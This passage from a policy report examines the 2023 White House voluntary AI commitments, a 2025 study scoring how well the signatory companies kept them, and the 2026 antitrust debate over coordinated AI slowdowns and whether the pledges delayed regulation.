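The companies also made promises that were not among the ten recommendations, such as adding watermarks or other marks of origin to AI-generated audio and images. They promised to publish a report on each significant new model, covering its abilities, limitations, safety evaluations and adversarial testing results. This promise may have done more for verification than some of the ten recommendations would have. The 2020 report had described such documentation as a path to transparency but made no recommendation about it.

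Brundage and colleagues had asked developers to use red teaming to explore the risks of their systems. The White House text was more specific, listing risks that deserved significant attention, including help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, and bias. An outsider can check whether a company's published tests covered each of these.

The scope was much narrower than the list suggests. Promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company could have released a new model as capable as GPT-4 without testing it and still have kept its promises. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and the wording changed to cover any model more powerful than the signatory's own best one. Apple joined in July 2024.

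The overlap with the 2020 report is weak evidence of influence, because the proposals that most closely match the pledges are the least original. Red teams, bug bounties and sharing information about threats were all standard practice in computer security long before 2020, and the people who drafted the pledges could have taken them from there. A promise to account in detail for the computing power behind one project would have been much stronger evidence, since few people were asking for that, but the pledges contain nothing so distinctive.

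### How well companies kept the promises

The pledges came with no arrangements for checking them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check them from outside the companies. They divided the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the pledges' wording, and applied them to all 16 signatories. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 76%. The whole team settled the rest.

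The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places.

| Promise, or part of one | Result |
|---|---|
| Marks of origin for AI-generated sound and pictures | 92% on average |
| Encouraging outsiders to report flaws | 34% on average |
| Security of model weights | 17% on average |
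| Red teaming that covers every listed danger | 2 of 16 companies |
| Sharing non-public information with the government | 2 of 16 companies |
| Helping citizens understand AI | No company |

The highest result is misleading because half of the companies made no models that produce sound or pictures and got credit for a promise that did not apply to them. Excluding that promise, the overall average would be about 47%.

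The result for outside reporting is too harsh. The companies had promised to set up a bounty, contest or prize, *or* to add AI systems to an existing bug bounty. Wang and colleagues made these two separate indicators, so a company that did only one kept its promise but scored 50%. Eight companies scored zero and the other eight had each done at least one of the two, so half of the signatories had kept the promise as written. That is still poor, because the promise is easy to keep and a bounty programme has to be public for people to enter it.

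The paper gives two different averages for the security of model weights, 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its main text. Eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five scored above two-thirds, so the average can't be higher than 21%, and 17% is probably correct. A low score doesn't necessarily mean poor security. Companies have good reasons not to describe their defences in public, and apart from promising public reports, they had never committed to publishing proof. But some companies found safe things to disclose, such as the existence of a programme to detect insider threats.

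The study measured what companies could show, so it doesn't establish what they would have done without the pledges. For example, every company reported its models' capabilities, but they might have done so anyway because it is good advertising. Wang and colleagues suggested that signatories publish a report six months after making a promise, explaining what they had done and what they had changed because of it. They also wanted each promise to specify what evidence would show that it had been kept. Brundage and colleagues had made much the same argument about ethics principles in 2020.

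### Why safety is no defence in competition law

In the 2020 report, Brundage and colleagues warned that competition law (antitrust law in the US) could be an obstacle to some of their proposals. It restricts what rival companies may agree with one another, and they wrote that American courts had consistently rejected safety as an excuse for restricting competition.

The leading case is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics prohibited members from bidding against one another on price. It argued that price competition would lead to cheap, hasty engineering and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court didn't need to decide whether this was true. Congress had already chosen to favour competition when it passed the antitrust laws, so a defendant could not justify a restriction by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

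This is awkward for AI developers because the "race to the bottom" argument closely resembles the engineers' argument. Companies that agreed to slow down because competition was making them careless would be asking a court to accept reasoning that the Supreme Court rejected in 1978.

Courts condemn some agreements between rivals almost automatically, such as agreements to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which means examining the industry, the history and nature of the agreement, and its overall effect on competition. An agreement that helps companies make better products can pass this test, so safety can help indirectly if it makes a product better. But a court won't weigh the lives an agreement saves against the harm it does to competition.

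Applied to the kinds of cooperation in the 2020 report, the rules suggest roughly this:

- *Sharing tools and methods for red teaming* spreads useful know-how and leaves each company free to compete, so the risk is low.
- *Exchanging details of a flaw or incident* should usually be acceptable if the companies leave out prices, launch dates and product plans.
- *Exchanging research plans* is much riskier, even for a good purpose, because a company that knows its rival isn't working on something has less reason to hurry.
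- *Agreeing to delay a model* directly restricts what customers can buy, and is the most dangerous of the four.

Brundage and colleagues advised companies to specify in advance what they may and may not share. Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield, one of the report's lead authors, examined the conflict in a 2021 law journal article. Citing their analysis, Avin and colleagues proposed putting an independent party between the rivals. If an auditor inspects two companies and publishes only its conclusions, each learns whether the other keeps its promises without learning its secrets. An outside red team could work the same way. Avin and colleagues thought common standards could also be safe if a government required them or the companies developed them openly.

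Competition law is therefore a poor excuse for most of what companies have left undone. A developer doesn't need an agreement with its rivals to hire an auditor, keep good logs, pay for reports of bias or publish its own incidents. The law is a much bigger obstacle to a joint slowdown, which verification was partly meant to make possible. Even where the law prohibits an agreement to slow down, it may allow companies to check whether their rivals have slowed down.

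### The 2026 dispute over a slowdown

The problem became practical in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive called for antitrust permission so that rivals could coordinate to slow development. The chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Andrew Ferguson, responded the following week that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that wanted exemptions while lobbying for regulation. He was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic, according to Godoy's *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (2026). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that the companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. Senators had already sought a narrow one in the annual defence bill, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026).

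The legal risk was real. On 21 September, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported on a suit alleging that the four companies had coordinated to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers. Even an unsuccessful lawsuit can make the companies' lawyers more cautious about harmless meetings, though a lawsuit is not proof of what the companies agreed.

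Companies also had less official guidance than in 2020. In December 2024, the FTC and the Department of Justice (DOJ) withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. According to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), the agencies said the guidelines failed to reflect important court decisions and didn't address technologies such as AI. FTC and DOJ (2026) acknowledged that the withdrawal had left industry without guidance in an important area, and requested public comments on possible new guidance, including on information sharing.

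In November, antitrust experts were still calling for guidance. Most of those quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption for AI safety but thought official advice would help. Several mentioned business review letters, in which the DOJ tells companies how it views a plan before they carry it out. One cited the engineers' case in arguing against letting agencies weigh safety against competition, because agencies have no expertise in safety and would soon be asked to weigh other social goals too. Another noted that industries have long used safety as an excuse for standards that keep competitors out.

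That history is a good reason to refuse a broad exemption, but a weaker reason to refuse a letter approving one specific arrangement, such as an independent body that collects incident reports, because the agency could examine the details and object to any it disliked. Miller argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already left companies more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggested. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reported that a senior US antitrust official wanted to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them.

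A law that imposed the same duties on every developer would avoid much of this difficulty, because the companies would not need to agree among themselves. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request for an exemption a "ruse". Whether or not that is fair, a company that sincerely wanted a safe slowdown could ask Congress to require one.

### Did pledges delay regulation?

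Critics argue that voluntary mechanisms help companies delay binding rules. A company that has signed a pledge can tell legislators that it is already dealing with the problem, and a government that has announced one can appear to have acted. Wang and colleagues warned that a public commitment can make a company seem to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing.

Later events give this view some support. The White House described the 2023 promises as only a first step towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep them until regulations covered the same issues. By December 2026, Congress had not passed a law creating such obligations, and the newest federal measure, the White House Accord, was another voluntary agreement.

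But it is hard to show that the pledges caused the delay. Three months after the first companies signed, President Biden issued an executive order requiring some reporting, so the pledges did not stop his administration from going further. His successor revoked the order. The EU, California, New York and Illinois all passed binding laws after the pledges. Disagreement in Congress and the change of government seem at least as important as the pledges.

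Brundage and colleagues wrote in 2020 that private auditing should complement government regulation, not replace it. The *Science* article presented the mechanisms as a way to make regulation better targeted and more effective. But companies can also cite mechanisms designed to support a law as a reason not to pass one. Legislators can guard against this by setting an expiry date for a pledge, or by asking companies for evidence that they kept it before accepting another.
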